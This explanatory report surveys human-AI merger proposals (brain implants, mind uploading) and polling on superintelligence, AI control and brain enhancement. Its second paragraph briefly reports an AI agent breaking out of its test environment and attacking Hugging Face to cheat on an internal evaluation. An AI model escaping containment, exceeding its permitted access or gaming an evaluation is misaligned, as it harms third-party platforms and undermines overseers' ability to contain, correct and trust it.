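# How people would respond to superintelligence, and whether they would merge with it

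## What merging with AI means, and how reactions to it can be studied

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task, including research, strategy and persuasion. Human-AI merger means joining a human mind to AI so closely that the two work as one, whether through a brain implant or by living in fully digital form. Since the 1980s, a few technologists have argued that people should merge with machines before machines overtake them. Nobody knows how the wider public would respond to superintelligence or to an offer of merger, because no population has faced either.

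Until recently the question was remote even for the people building AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, recalls that a decade ago he and his colleagues talked about superintelligence over lunch without expecting to see it. In July 2026 he said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). The term refers to a point at which machine intelligence overtakes humanity and nobody can predict further technological progress. A week earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, replied that the agent was still pursuing a task that people had set, and that OpenAI could still shut it down. As of December 2026, the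 strongest systems match or beat human experts at many intellectual tasks but still fail at others. They do not meet the definition of superintelligence, and people disagree about how far short they fall.

### Degrees of merger

Proposals for merging with AI differ in how closely they would join the person to the machine and in whether the person could later undo it. The mildest arrangement is daily reliance on AI for advice, writing or company. This is not strictly merger, since the user remains a separate mind and can close the program, but some people see it as a beginning. Altman has suggested that merger might start with people becoming "really close friends with a chatbot", a remark that the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) quotes with alarm in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*.

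A brain-computer interface is an implanted or worn device that passes signals between a brain and a computer. Present implants are therapies that restore abilities lost to illness or injury. Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, was using it about ten hours a day in 2025, according to R&D World. He used it to control a computer, play chess, browse the web and send texts that had previously taken him minutes each. Academic teams have built speech implants that reach 62 to 78 words per minute in the laboratory.

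Enhancement is the use of technology to raise a healthy person's abilities, and implants designed for patients could in principle be used for it too. According to Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019), researchers hope eventually to put interfaces into healthy people, for communication or for a very efficient link to an electronic device. OpenAI announced in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that it was backing the first funding round of a laboratory that Altman co-founded in a personal capacity. Merge Labs wants to pass far more information per second between brains and computers, and OpenAI expects such interfaces to let "anyone" interact seamlessly with AI. The round raised $252 million, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Backs Merge Labs in Push Toward Brain-Computer Interfaces*.

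Everything beyond this point is hypothetical. In *After Life*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1989) imagined an operation that gradually replaces a conscious patient's brain tissue. A robot surgeon opens the skull, scans the top few millimetres of the brain and writes a program that models how that layer behaves. The patient presses a button to switch from the living tissue to the program, and repeats the test until satisfied that nothing feels different. The surgeon then makes the connection permanent, removes the redundant cells and moves down to the next layer. At the end the skull is empty, the body dies and the patient, now in a machine, opens a new pair of eyes. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes a version in which tiny robots each attach to a single neuron, learn to imitate it, replace it and move on to another.

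Mind uploading means copying a brain's structure into a computer, expecting the person's mind to run there. Chalmers counts gradual replacement as a slow form of it, but the term usually makes people think of a whole-brain scan.

### How uploading is supposed to work

Scientists who work toward this goal call it whole brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three stages. First, researchers record the activity of neurons in a living brain to learn how the cells behave. They then map the wiring, which they can do only after death. They preserve the brain chemically, remove it, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick, and image each section with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. Finally, modellers build a network with the same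 wiring, tune it until its activity matches the recordings, and connect it to a simulated or robotic body.

Zanichelli and colleagues use "emulation" only for a model that reproduces the internal causes of behaviour as well as the behaviour. They give a language model trained on someone's diary as an example of a mere simulation. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would probably invent one. An emulation would have the memory, or would report that there was none. The distinction matters for public reactions because it is already feasible to make a chatbot that imitates a dead relative, but not to emulate one.

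Scientists are still far from being able to emulate a human brain. They have complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains, but no method yet records individual signals from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The cost of tracing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 in the original work on a roundworm to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* gives a figure of around 86 billion neurons for a human brain, so mapping one would cost about $8.6 trillion even at the lower price. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that emulating a human brain is "likely a few decades away". Chalmers raises the possibility that superintelligent AI would bring extraordinary technology of its own, in which case current estimates may be unreliable.

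Uploading by slicing the brain is destructive, so the original person is gone by the time the copy starts. Non-destructive uploading would need a scanner that could record every connection from outside a living head, and Chalmers saw no such technology on the horizon. Someone who agrees to destructive uploading is agreeing to leave biological life, which means giving up the living body for good in order to continue in a digital or artificial form. Moravec's patient has done this, but someone who gets an implant, or who makes a copy and carries on living, has not.

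People dispute whether the copy would be the same person. Suppose a scan leaves Dave unharmed and a digital Dave wakes up in the computer. Most people would say that the man in the chair is Dave and the other is a copy. If so, it is hard to see why killing the man in the chair would turn the copy into him. Moravec, in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, rejected this view as "body identity" and held that a person is a pattern, which survives wherever the pattern continues. Others doubt that a computer could be conscious at all, in which case the person would not survive as an upload. Chalmers leans toward survival but writes that he would hesitate before undergoing the destructive procedure. He also cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 professional philosophers about a related case, a teleporter that rebuilds a person from new matter. In that survey, 38% accepted or leaned toward calling it survival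 and 31% death. Given this disagreement among specialists, a member of the public could refuse to upload without having misunderstood the offer.

### Who proposed merger, and why

The motive for merging has changed little since Moravec, who wanted to take part in discovery rather than spend a long life "staring stupidly at our ultra-intelligent machines" while they described their findings in baby talk. The futurist Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a wider audience in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts that Kurzweil predicted human-level AI around 2029 and an effective merger of humans and computers around 2045.

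Musk has presented merger as self-defence. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, he compared humans living beside a superintelligence to the gorillas and chimpanzees that humans have confined to small corners of the world, and gave "symbiosis" with AI as Neuralink's long-term aim. Altman reasoned similarly in his 2017 essay "The Merge", which Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) quotes. He argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he thought, humanity would serve as a "biological bootloader", named after the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. According to Arena's *The Silicon Man*, Musk had used the same image in 2014, when he hoped that humans were more than that. By October 2026 he was writing that spreading superintelligence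 to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", and many readers took him to be welcoming humanity's replacement.

Torres objects on two grounds. First, Torres expects billionaires to own the computers on which digital minds run and to keep everyone else out. This prediction is based on how the very rich live now, and cheap copying could prove it wrong. The second objection concerns what would be left of the people who got in. Uploaded minds could share memories and traits so freely that the boundaries between individuals would dissolve, and Torres concludes that they would be a new species. Moravec would probably have agreed, but he welcomed the change, forecasting that people would in the long run remember mostly other people's experiences.

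### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Torres wrote in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (October 2026) that practically none of the world's 8.3 billion people want a superintelligence to take over, and that the vast majority do not want to become uploaded minds. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other. People who oppose building superintelligence as a matter of policy might still have to decide whether to merge with it themselves if it is built anyway. Altman, for example, recommends merging because he expects the machines to come anyway.

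Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) found in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* that 63% of US adults in 2023 supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI. That figure is evidence about whether people want the technology to exist, but it doesn't show how many of them would accept an implant once their colleagues had one.

Whether people would let others merge is a separate question. A woman might refuse to upload herself and still think her neighbour has the right to. If most people reason as she does, no law will stop the neighbour, and people who abstain may face growing pressure to join in. Social scientists call it a collective trap when people adopt something because others have, though many would prefer that nobody had it.

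### What hypothetical answers are worth

A stated preference is what people say they would choose in a hypothetical case, and a revealed preference is what they choose when the option is real and has consequences. Nearly all the direct evidence on merger comes from stated preferences, which often differ from revealed ones. For example, Anthis and colleagues note that people report serious concern about privacy but do little to protect it online. They add that the attitude can still matter more than the behaviour. Many people who never recycled voluntarily vote for compulsory recycling, and would rather have lawmakers follow their opinion than their habits. A poll may therefore be a fair guide to which laws on merger people would support, but a poor guide to whether they would merge themselves.

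Survey results also depend on who answers. Some studies recruit or weight a sample to match a whole population, as Anthis and colleagues did with 3,500 US adults over three rounds of questions in 2021 and 2023. Others rely on volunteers from online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. These volunteers are likely to be more comfortable with computers than the average citizen. They can still work well in an experiment that compares two randomly assigned groups, since both groups share the same slant, but the percentage of them who would accept a brain implant shouldn't be used as an estimate for the country.

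Even a perfectly representative sample would not solve the problem that the subject is unfamiliar. Someone who first hears of mind uploading in a questionnaire has no existing view to report, as they might on taxes, and may make up an answer on the spot from the wording, the previous question or a half-remembered film. Such answers change easily. In an experiment by Lima and colleagues that Anthis and colleagues describe, online participants mostly opposed giving rights to AI, but a brief correction of common misconceptions significantly raised their support. A question about uploading also has to leave out many details, such as whether the scan kills the person, what it costs and how many of their friends have already done it.

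That last omission may matter most. Chalmers predicts that few people will seriously doubt the consciousness of friends and relatives who have partly artificial brains but behave as they always did. If he is right, people's refusals today are a poor guide to how they would respond once they know people with such brains. Some of today's reluctance may also be status quo bias, a preference for the present state simply because it is the present state. The same bias would favour merger once merger had become ordinary.

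For these reasons, no single kind of evidence is enough. Surveys record attitudes, and psychological experiments show how those attitudes change when researchers vary the details of the choice. People's behaviour toward today's AI, and toward earlier technologies that entered the body or upset settled beliefs, shows what they choose in practice, though these cases only partly resemble merger. Historical mass movements show how far large groups have gone because of a promise or a fear. Models of social change connect individual choices to the outcome for a whole society. In a threshold model, for example, each person joins once enough others have, so a few early adopters can sometimes bring in a population that refused at first.

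## Polls on superintelligence and on life under it

Pollsters have asked Americans about AI in general for years, but only a few have described superintelligence to them and asked whether anyone should build it. In each of those polls, a majority opposed building it, at least under present conditions, though the size of the majority depended a good deal on the question. More recently, pollsters have asked how people would feel about living in a world where AI has succeeded.

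### Whether anyone should build it

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is the most detailed of these polls. Bryson Gillette, a US public affairs firm, surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The firm reached respondents by text message and through an online panel, and weighted the answers to match the national population. It described "superhuman AI" to them as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks, including scientific discovery, strategic planning and the design of better AI.

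In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% of all Americans surveyed opposed developing superintelligence under current conditions. That included 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it and 34% who would wait until developers had confirmed that they could control it and make it safe. Another 16% were content for development to go ahead as normal business or faster, including 5% who wanted it "as quickly as possible". The rest were ambivalent or unsure.

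The institute had reason to want a result like this. In its summary, it accused leading AI companies of racing toward superhuman systems while many of them hampered efforts to create guardrails. Respondents read a description that mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", but they also read that many AI researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. A sponsor with no position might have left that out. The institute encouraged independent researchers to run more such studies.

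Each of the six possible benefits that respondents were asked about had majority support as a reason to develop superintelligence. Solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason according to 67%, and creating abundance and eliminating scarcity according to 66%. The least popular benefit was the one closest to merger, "expanding human capabilities and consciousness", which 53% considered a good reason and 23% a bad one.

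Bryson Gillette also tested respondents on what AI could already do. Of those with high scores, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, against 49% of those with low scores, so ignorance doesn't explain the opposition. Low scorers were also less impressed by the benefits, which may mean they had weaker views on the whole subject. By contrast, 46% of people who described themselves as having advanced or expert knowledge supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of people who worked in AI.

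At the end of September 2026, Bryson Gillette polled voters on the subject again, asking 1,000 registered voters about superintelligent AI, which it described as smarter than people at almost everything, from research to persuasion. As Mousicos reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026), 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% believed that humans would keep little or no control over it. Nothing indicates that either figure excludes undecided voters. The 58% doesn't show that opposition fell from 64% during the year, because the earlier poll covered all adults and its 64% included people who would accept the technology once it was safe. Because the same firm ran both polls, any bias in its methods could affect both results.

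The most lopsided answer comes from an informal source, the blog post *My hobby*, in which a blogger paid a commercial polling service to ask the US public what the blogger calls "deranged" questions. Only 6% thought building superintelligent AI would be a good idea, and 75% thought it a bad one. The service weights its online respondents to match the census, but its terms forbid the blogger to name it and the post gives no sample sizes, so these numbers deserve less trust than the others. A version of the question about AI that recursively improves itself drew slightly more support, with 12% in favour and 69% against. Specialists often regard self-improvement as the most dangerous step, so some respondents may have been reacting to how the words sounded.

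In a 2023 survey of 1,099 US adults, 63% of those with an opinion supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*). This figure excludes people who answered "no opinion", so the share of all respondents who supported the ban was lower.

Polls differ more sharply on whether the public thinks superintelligence is possible. When the blogger described superhuman AI to respondents in mid-2025, 25% thought it would ever be possible, and 35% did when he repeated the poll about six months later. Yet in Bryson Gillette's poll, taken between the two, 67% expected someone to develop it. Bryson Gillette had told its respondents that Meta and OpenAI intended to build superhuman AI, which probably made the idea seem more realistic. If the blogger's figures are even roughly right, many of the people who called superintelligence a bad idea also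 thought it could never exist.

### General fears in autumn 2026

Established pollsters have better samples, but they mostly ask about AI as a whole. Some of their questions touch on the fears that superintelligence raises. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in September 2026, after a series of warnings about rogue AI agents, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, while 25% were not concerned. More people worried about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33%). The poll also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

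The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research surveyed 2,140 adults in the last week of September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of all adults held that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Another 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

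CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans in September wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 59% of people surveyed in August wanted strict regulation, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. The share of Americans who called themselves angry about AI had risen from 19% in late 2024 to 30%. Even among people who used AI every day, 48% were worried about it, compared with half of the public.

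Quinnipiac's figures suggest that frightening news did not produce these results. In March 2026, before the summer's incidents with AI agents, 55% of its respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, 53% did.

Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, compared five surveys from 2026 to see whether different questions about AI gave similar results (*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, 2026). In all five, more people were negative about AI than positive. Very few were strongly enthusiastic. In an Ipsos survey, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". Roser included only probability samples, which are selected at random from the population, because results from opt-in panels, which anyone can join, can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll he cites, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that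 the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew Research Center put the same question to a random sample, 3% agreed.

By Roser's standard, the evidence about superintelligence is weaker than the evidence about AI in general. The blogger used an online polling service, and Bryson Gillette relied partly on an online panel. Their findings are believable mainly because they agree in direction with those of better surveys.

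### How much the question matters

Offering a middle answer can greatly change how popular AI appears in a poll. In June 2026, Pew asked Americans whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI, and let them choose something in between. The results were 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, and 37% in between. Quinnipiac's question in March offered only more harm or more good, and 55% chose harm while 34% chose good. The questions differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that many people who take a middle answer lean positive when they have to choose.

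Many Americans seem to find AI useful but would still like less of it, or at least would like it to come later. In the 2023 survey by Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 49% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine, 2.5% thought it was too slow and 19% were uncertain. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* compares this with a poll by the AI Policy Institute, in which 72% preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up. Most people who might have called the pace "fine" apparently preferred slower development to faster.

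The share who want to stop AI altogether varies even more. Quinnipiac gave people four options for what US companies should do, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 64% favoured an immediate pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe. In a November 2026 poll by Blue Rose Research, 58% said they would press a button to stop AI from advancing. Quinnipiac's figure is probably lower because the option of slowing down attracted people who might otherwise have chosen to stop. The button may also have appealed to more people because they could imagine it stopping every country at once, whereas a halt by US companies alone would leave China free to continue.

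People can also answer the same question differently depending on the questions around it. The Sentience Institute, a research non-profit, runs a repeated survey called Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). In 2023 it asked two separate national samples, within a few months of each other, whether they supported a global ban on developing sentience in AI. Excluding people without an opinion, support was 62% in the questionnaire that dealt mainly with the moral treatment of AI and 70% in the one that dealt mainly with its dangers. Some of the gap could be due to chance, but some is probably due to respondents thinking about danger beforehand.

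The choice of respondents had a similar effect. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) gave the same questionnaire to a national sample of 1,099 adults and to 1,510 people recruited through the "Representative Sample" option on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The ban on sentient AI had 66% support in the national sample and 57% on Prolific. Prolific users were more familiar with AI and saw less risk in it; 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, against 29% of the national sample. Differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI did not explain most of the gap, so researchers can't reliably correct for it afterwards. Many psychological experiments on AI use samples like the Prolific one.

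Some changes of wording made little difference. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) found 69.1% support for a pause in AI development under one wording and 65.9% under another. A more general problem is that respondents tend to agree with whatever a pollster proposes. The Future of Life Institute's poll found 73% support for slow, heavily regulated development, but regulating AI "like software" and regulating it like pharmaceuticals were both among the three most popular approaches. Making people choose between policies avoids this problem. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute gave 1,007 likely voters a series of such choices, and mandatory safety standards beat every alternative (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026), so the tendency to agree doesn't fully explain the demand for rules.

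### Five years of the AIMS survey

The AIMS survey is the best evidence of how these attitudes have changed, because it has asked the same core questions since before ChatGPT existed. Its five waves ran in 2021, 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026, each with a new sample of between 1,099 and 1,344 US adults and a margin of error of about three points. The survey is mostly about sentient AI, which it defines as AI that can have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. A system could be superintelligent without being sentient, or the reverse, so support for a ban on sentient AI is only indirect evidence of views on superintelligence.

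The table combines results from Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) with earlier reports and with figures from Gault's *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (2026).

| Share who agree | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Support a global ban on developing sentience in AI | 58% | 69% |
| Think AI may be harmful to people | 69% | 82% |
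| Think sentient AI deserves respect | 75% | 64% |
| Support welfare standards for sentient AI | 59% | 51% |
| Would include sentient AI in the moral circle | 48% | 37% |
| Support legal rights for sentient AI | 37% | 31% |

The 2021 percentages leave out people who answered "no opinion". *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) reports that about 15% chose that answer on the questions about bans, so about 49% of all adults supported banning sentient AI in 2021. The institute presumably calculated the 2026 figures in the same way, since it compares them directly with the earlier ones. If the share without an opinion has also stayed the same, about 59% of all adults now support the ban.

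Support for the ban rose steadily, to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. The first increase was too small to mean much. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) compared 93 measures between 2021 and 2023 and found a statistically significant change in only nine, including an increase in how threatening people found AI. But an 11-point rise over five years is well beyond what chance would produce in samples of this size.

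The 82% agreed that robots and AIs "may be harmful", a statement that did not mention sentience, although Gault describes them as believing that sentient machines will be harmful to humans. People can easily agree that something may be harmful, such as cars or medicines, without wanting to give it up. The rise from 69% to 82% is more informative than the 82% itself.

Other surveys broadly support the trend. Roser notes that in Pew's surveys, Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. In Gallup's surveys with Bentley University, however, attitudes improved for two years before cooling in 2026, especially among young adults. Gallup asks about AI's overall effects and its use by businesses, so people may have come to like AI more as a product for a while without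 becoming more supportive of creating artificial minds.

Concern for the welfare of AI fell as fear of it grew. Pauketat, who leads the survey, argues that people are reacting against the moral inclusion of sentient AI "as if they were already here". Within the 2023 samples, people who saw more danger in AI also tended to show less concern for how humans treat it. This is only a correlation, and either attitude could cause the other. The Sentience Institute wants humanity to extend its moral concern to more kinds of beings, so it had no motive to find that concern shrinking.

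These results count somewhat against the idea that people will accept artificial minds as they get used to them. Between 2021 and 2023 more Americans came to see AI as having emotions and feelings, but by 2026 that share had fallen back to its old level, even though far more people were talking to chatbots. People also felt less socially connected to AI. About 17% think that some current AI is sentient, compared with 18% in 2021. This is not a direct test of Chalmers's prediction that few people would doubt the consciousness of friends with partly artificial brains, because chatbots were never human friends or relatives. But five years of contact with machines that talk fluently have not, on average, made Americans more welcoming. Anthis, who co-founded the institute, told Gault that he expects a growing divide between people who want to "coevolve" with AI and people who flatly oppose it,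 which an average would hide.

The questionnaire's definition of "robots/AIs" also includes virtual copies of human brains, which matters for merger. Taken literally, a ban on sentient AI would therefore cover conscious uploads, and only the 31% who support legal rights for sentient AI would give an uploaded person any legal rights. Few respondents can have had this in mind. If uploading ever became possible, its supporters would have to persuade the public to see an uploaded human primarily as a person rather than as an AI.

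### What people think of success

Opposing superintelligence because it might kill everyone is different from opposing it even if it works. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, tried to measure the second attitude by asking slightly more than 2,000 Americans, selected to represent the adult population, about the futures that AI laboratories present as desirable. The writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, published the main results in November:

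- 72% opposed legal rights for AI.
- 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions.
- 67% had a negative view of a future that AI runs.
- 65% opposed a world without work, 20% welcomed it and 15% were unsure.
- 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI.
- 58% would press a button to stop AI from advancing.
- 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all.

The answers on work add up to 100%, so they include people who were unsure. The other figures also appear to be shares of the whole sample. Teslo concludes that Americans are rejecting "AI gone right", and notes that a life without work is about as popular as an American takeover of Greenland, which 23% supported in a Pew survey. In Teslo's view, people sense that they would lose the influence they now have through their labour and their place in institutions. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment. It could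 happen even if no AI acted against its developers' wishes, so making AI safe in the narrow sense would not prevent it.

Some of the evidence fits this reading well. In May 2026, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked Americans to choose between two predictions. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 64% agreed that AI would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks, while 36% agreed that it would help them find greater purpose by freeing them from routine ones. The survey offered no middle answer, so some of the majority may not hold their view firmly, but most people still chose the pessimistic prediction over the optimistic one.

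That last point also suggests a different explanation, that people may like the future on offer but doubt they would receive it. Most working-age Americans depend on a job for their income, and many for their health insurance, so "a world without work" can sound like unemployment. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), an earlier study by the same firm, describes voters who believe that the elite has rigged the economy and is using AI to rig it further. In that study, 79% worried that the government had no plan for the displacement of whole industries. Quinnipiac's finding that 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies also fits this explanation. Abundance seems to be popular when the loss of jobs isn't mentioned, since 66% in the Future of Life Institute's poll saw it as a good reason to develop superhuman AI, while 65% oppose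 a world without work.

If distrust were the whole explanation, support should rise sharply when a question guarantees the benefits. The blogger behind *My hobby* accidentally came close to testing this. Surprised that so few people favoured a world of plenty, the blogger asked about it in three ways.

| What respondents had to imagine | In favour | Opposed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works on whatever they like, for as long as they like, and lives well, while robots do the rest | 51% | 25% | 24% |
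| The same freedom, with goods that appear by magic and that nobody else has to give up | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Everyone earns ten times as much as now, after inflation | 39% | 19% | 42% |

The version with magic involves no company to distrust and no robots to fear, yet it was less popular than the version with robots. This is a problem for the view that people only distrust those making the offer. But the question about income is a problem for Teslo too, because the scenario takes away nobody's work or influence and still only 39% were in favour. It is hard to believe that most Americans would turn down a tenfold raise, so many probably did not accept the premise, as the large share who chose neither answer suggests. Some may have thought of rising prices although the question excluded inflation, and others may have suspected a catch. The blogger had the same difficulty with a question about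 living forever, where telling people to assume that overpopulation and inequality had been solved barely changed their answers.

People evidently bring their own assumptions to a question about utopia and keep them even when a pollster asks them to set them aside. This makes it harder to take literally the finding that 65% oppose a world without work. A better test would randomly split a sample, promise one half a guaranteed income and a way to reverse the change, and compare the answers. If opposition stayed at 65% in both halves, Teslo's reading would be much stronger.

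Teslo's claims about control have better support. In the Blue Rose poll, 59% to 68% objected to AI running the world or making major decisions. AP-NORC, which used a better sample, found that about eight in ten want the government to keep AI under human control. In the 2026 AIMS survey, 85% wanted AI to be subservient to humans. Fewer people in the Blue Rose poll, 45%, wanted no superintelligent agents at all, so some of the public could apparently live alongside a very capable AI as long as people stayed in command. Musk and Altman present merger as an answer to the fear of AI being in charge, because a person who has merged with AI might not have to obey it. None of the Blue Rose questions that Teslo reports offered merger as an option.

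### Opinion outside the United States

All these polls sampled Americans, so they cannot show whether opposition to superintelligence is mainly American. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes a similar change in mood after a series of public warnings. But people can worry about AI's effects without opposing the building of superintelligence, and Britain resembles the United States in language, media and income. China and India together have about a third of the world's people, and their views may differ from Americans'. People who have seen technology raise living standards quickly within their own lifetimes might trust it more, while people with less protection against unemployment might fear it more, and the American polls can't show which effect would be stronger.

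## Surveys on brain implants and AI-enhanced humans

Pollsters have seldom asked about merging with AI in those words. They have more often asked about a brain implant that would help a healthy person think faster, which is probably as close to merging as most respondents can picture. Most Americans and Europeans surveyed said they would refuse one.

### The most recent surveys

Several surveys published in 2025 and 2026 bear on the subject, but most deal with something milder than an implant. EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices* (2026) describes a survey of 500 US consumers by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. 39% expressed interest in sensing devices that need no surgery and would help with sleep, focus or mood, and 29% said they would use devices controlled by thought. Investors have a reason to look for demand, and people who express interest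 in a device may not buy it.

A German experiment gives more evidence about people's reasons. In *The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation*, Wehrle, Krahnen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,142 members of an online panel to read one of twelve descriptions of a futuristic brain-computer interface, worn rather than implanted. The descriptions varied in which ability the device affected (sight, concentration or control of the hands) and in whether it restored a lost ability, maintained an average one, improved it, or took it beyond the usual range. Participants rated how fair and morally right the device was and said whether they would use it.

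Participants were more willing to use a device that restored an ability than one with any other purpose, and less willing to use one that acted on concentration than one that acted on sight or the hands. Both differences were modest, at roughly 0.4 of a point on a seven-point scale, and moral judgement statistically explained them. Once Wehrle and colleagues accounted for the moral ratings, neither the ability nor the purpose had a significant effect of its own. But they measured moral judgement without varying it, so some participants may have called a device fair because they already wanted it. Average willingness was 4.6, slightly above the midpoint. The lead authors work for Volkswagen, and a second experiment put the device on drivers' heads.

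*Community perspectives regarding brain-computer interfaces* (El-Osta, Al Ammouri et al., 2025) surveyed 806 UK adults on which kinds of interface they would personally consider for various purposes, with more than one answer allowed. If they were completely paralysed, 78% would consider an implant. Only 13% would consider one to improve their memory or attention, but 48% would consider a non-invasive device for that purpose, so for many of them the obstacle was surgery rather than enhancement. Most participants were recruited through Prolific and two thirds were atheists, so the percentages do not represent the UK as a whole.

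The largest of the recent surveys got the most favorable response. The European Commission's *European citizens' knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology* (2025) surveyed 34,207 people in 35 countries in autumn 2024. In the EU, 73% expected new technologies for "brain and cognitive enhancement" to have a positive effect on life over the next 20 years, while 55% expected the same of AI. The phrase appeared in a list with items such as nanotechnology and space exploration, and the list didn't mention chips or healthy people. A respondent who took the phrase to mean a treatment for dementia could easily have answered positively.

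None of these surveys repeats Pew Research Center's 2016 and 2021 question about whether Americans would want an implant for themselves.

### Pew's two surveys

In 2016 Pew surveyed 4,726 US adults (UPI, 2016). Pew Research Center's *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to ‘Enhance’ Human Abilities* reports that respondents first read that doctors were developing implants for people with an illness or disability, and then that healthy people might one day use a surgically implanted chip to gain "a much improved ability to concentrate and process information in everyday life". Of the respondents, 32% said they would want the implant and 66% said they would not.

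Pew surveyed people on the subject again in the first week of November 2021, using 10,260 adults from a panel it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. Pew Research Center's *Computer chips in human brains* describes the promised benefit as the ability "to far more quickly and accurately process information". This time 20% wanted the chip and 78% did not. 56% thought widespread use would be a bad idea for society, 13% thought it would be a good one and 31% were unsure.

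| Answers from US adults | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Would want the implant | 32% | 20% |
| Would not want it | 66% | 78% |
| Had heard at least a little about the idea | 38% | 37% |
| Consider it meddling with nature | 51% | 63% |
| Expect people to use it before its effects are understood | 74% | 78% |
| Expect it to make people more productive at work | 55% | 62% |
| Would find it more acceptable with an on-off control | 32% | 59% |

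A fall of 12 points is far too large to be chance in samples of this size, but it may not mean that people changed their minds. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* calls the two descriptions "similar though not identical". In the 2016 version the chip improved concentration, which many people feel they lack, while in the later one it improved speed and accuracy, which sound more like a machine's qualities. The other topics in the 2016 survey were gene editing and synthetic blood, whereas the 2021 survey also covered AI, and people who had just been thinking about AI may have seen the chip as part of it.

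The last row of the table is another reason for caution. If the two surveys were strictly comparable, Americans would have cooled toward the implant while becoming nearly twice as likely to be reassured by an on-off control. Differences between the questionnaires more plausibly explain at least some of this. Publicity probably didn't cause the fall, because the share who had heard of the idea barely changed. The two surveys therefore can't establish whether opinion moved, let alone how far, but they don't support the idea that Americans were warming to implants.

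### What changes people's answers

Public support for brain implants depends most on their purpose. In 2021, 77% of Americans favoured using brain chips to help paralysed people move, and 64% favoured using them to treat age-related mental decline. Support fell to 32% for turning thoughts into text. Searching the internet by thought, the closest of the four uses to merging with AI, had 25% support and 42% opposition.

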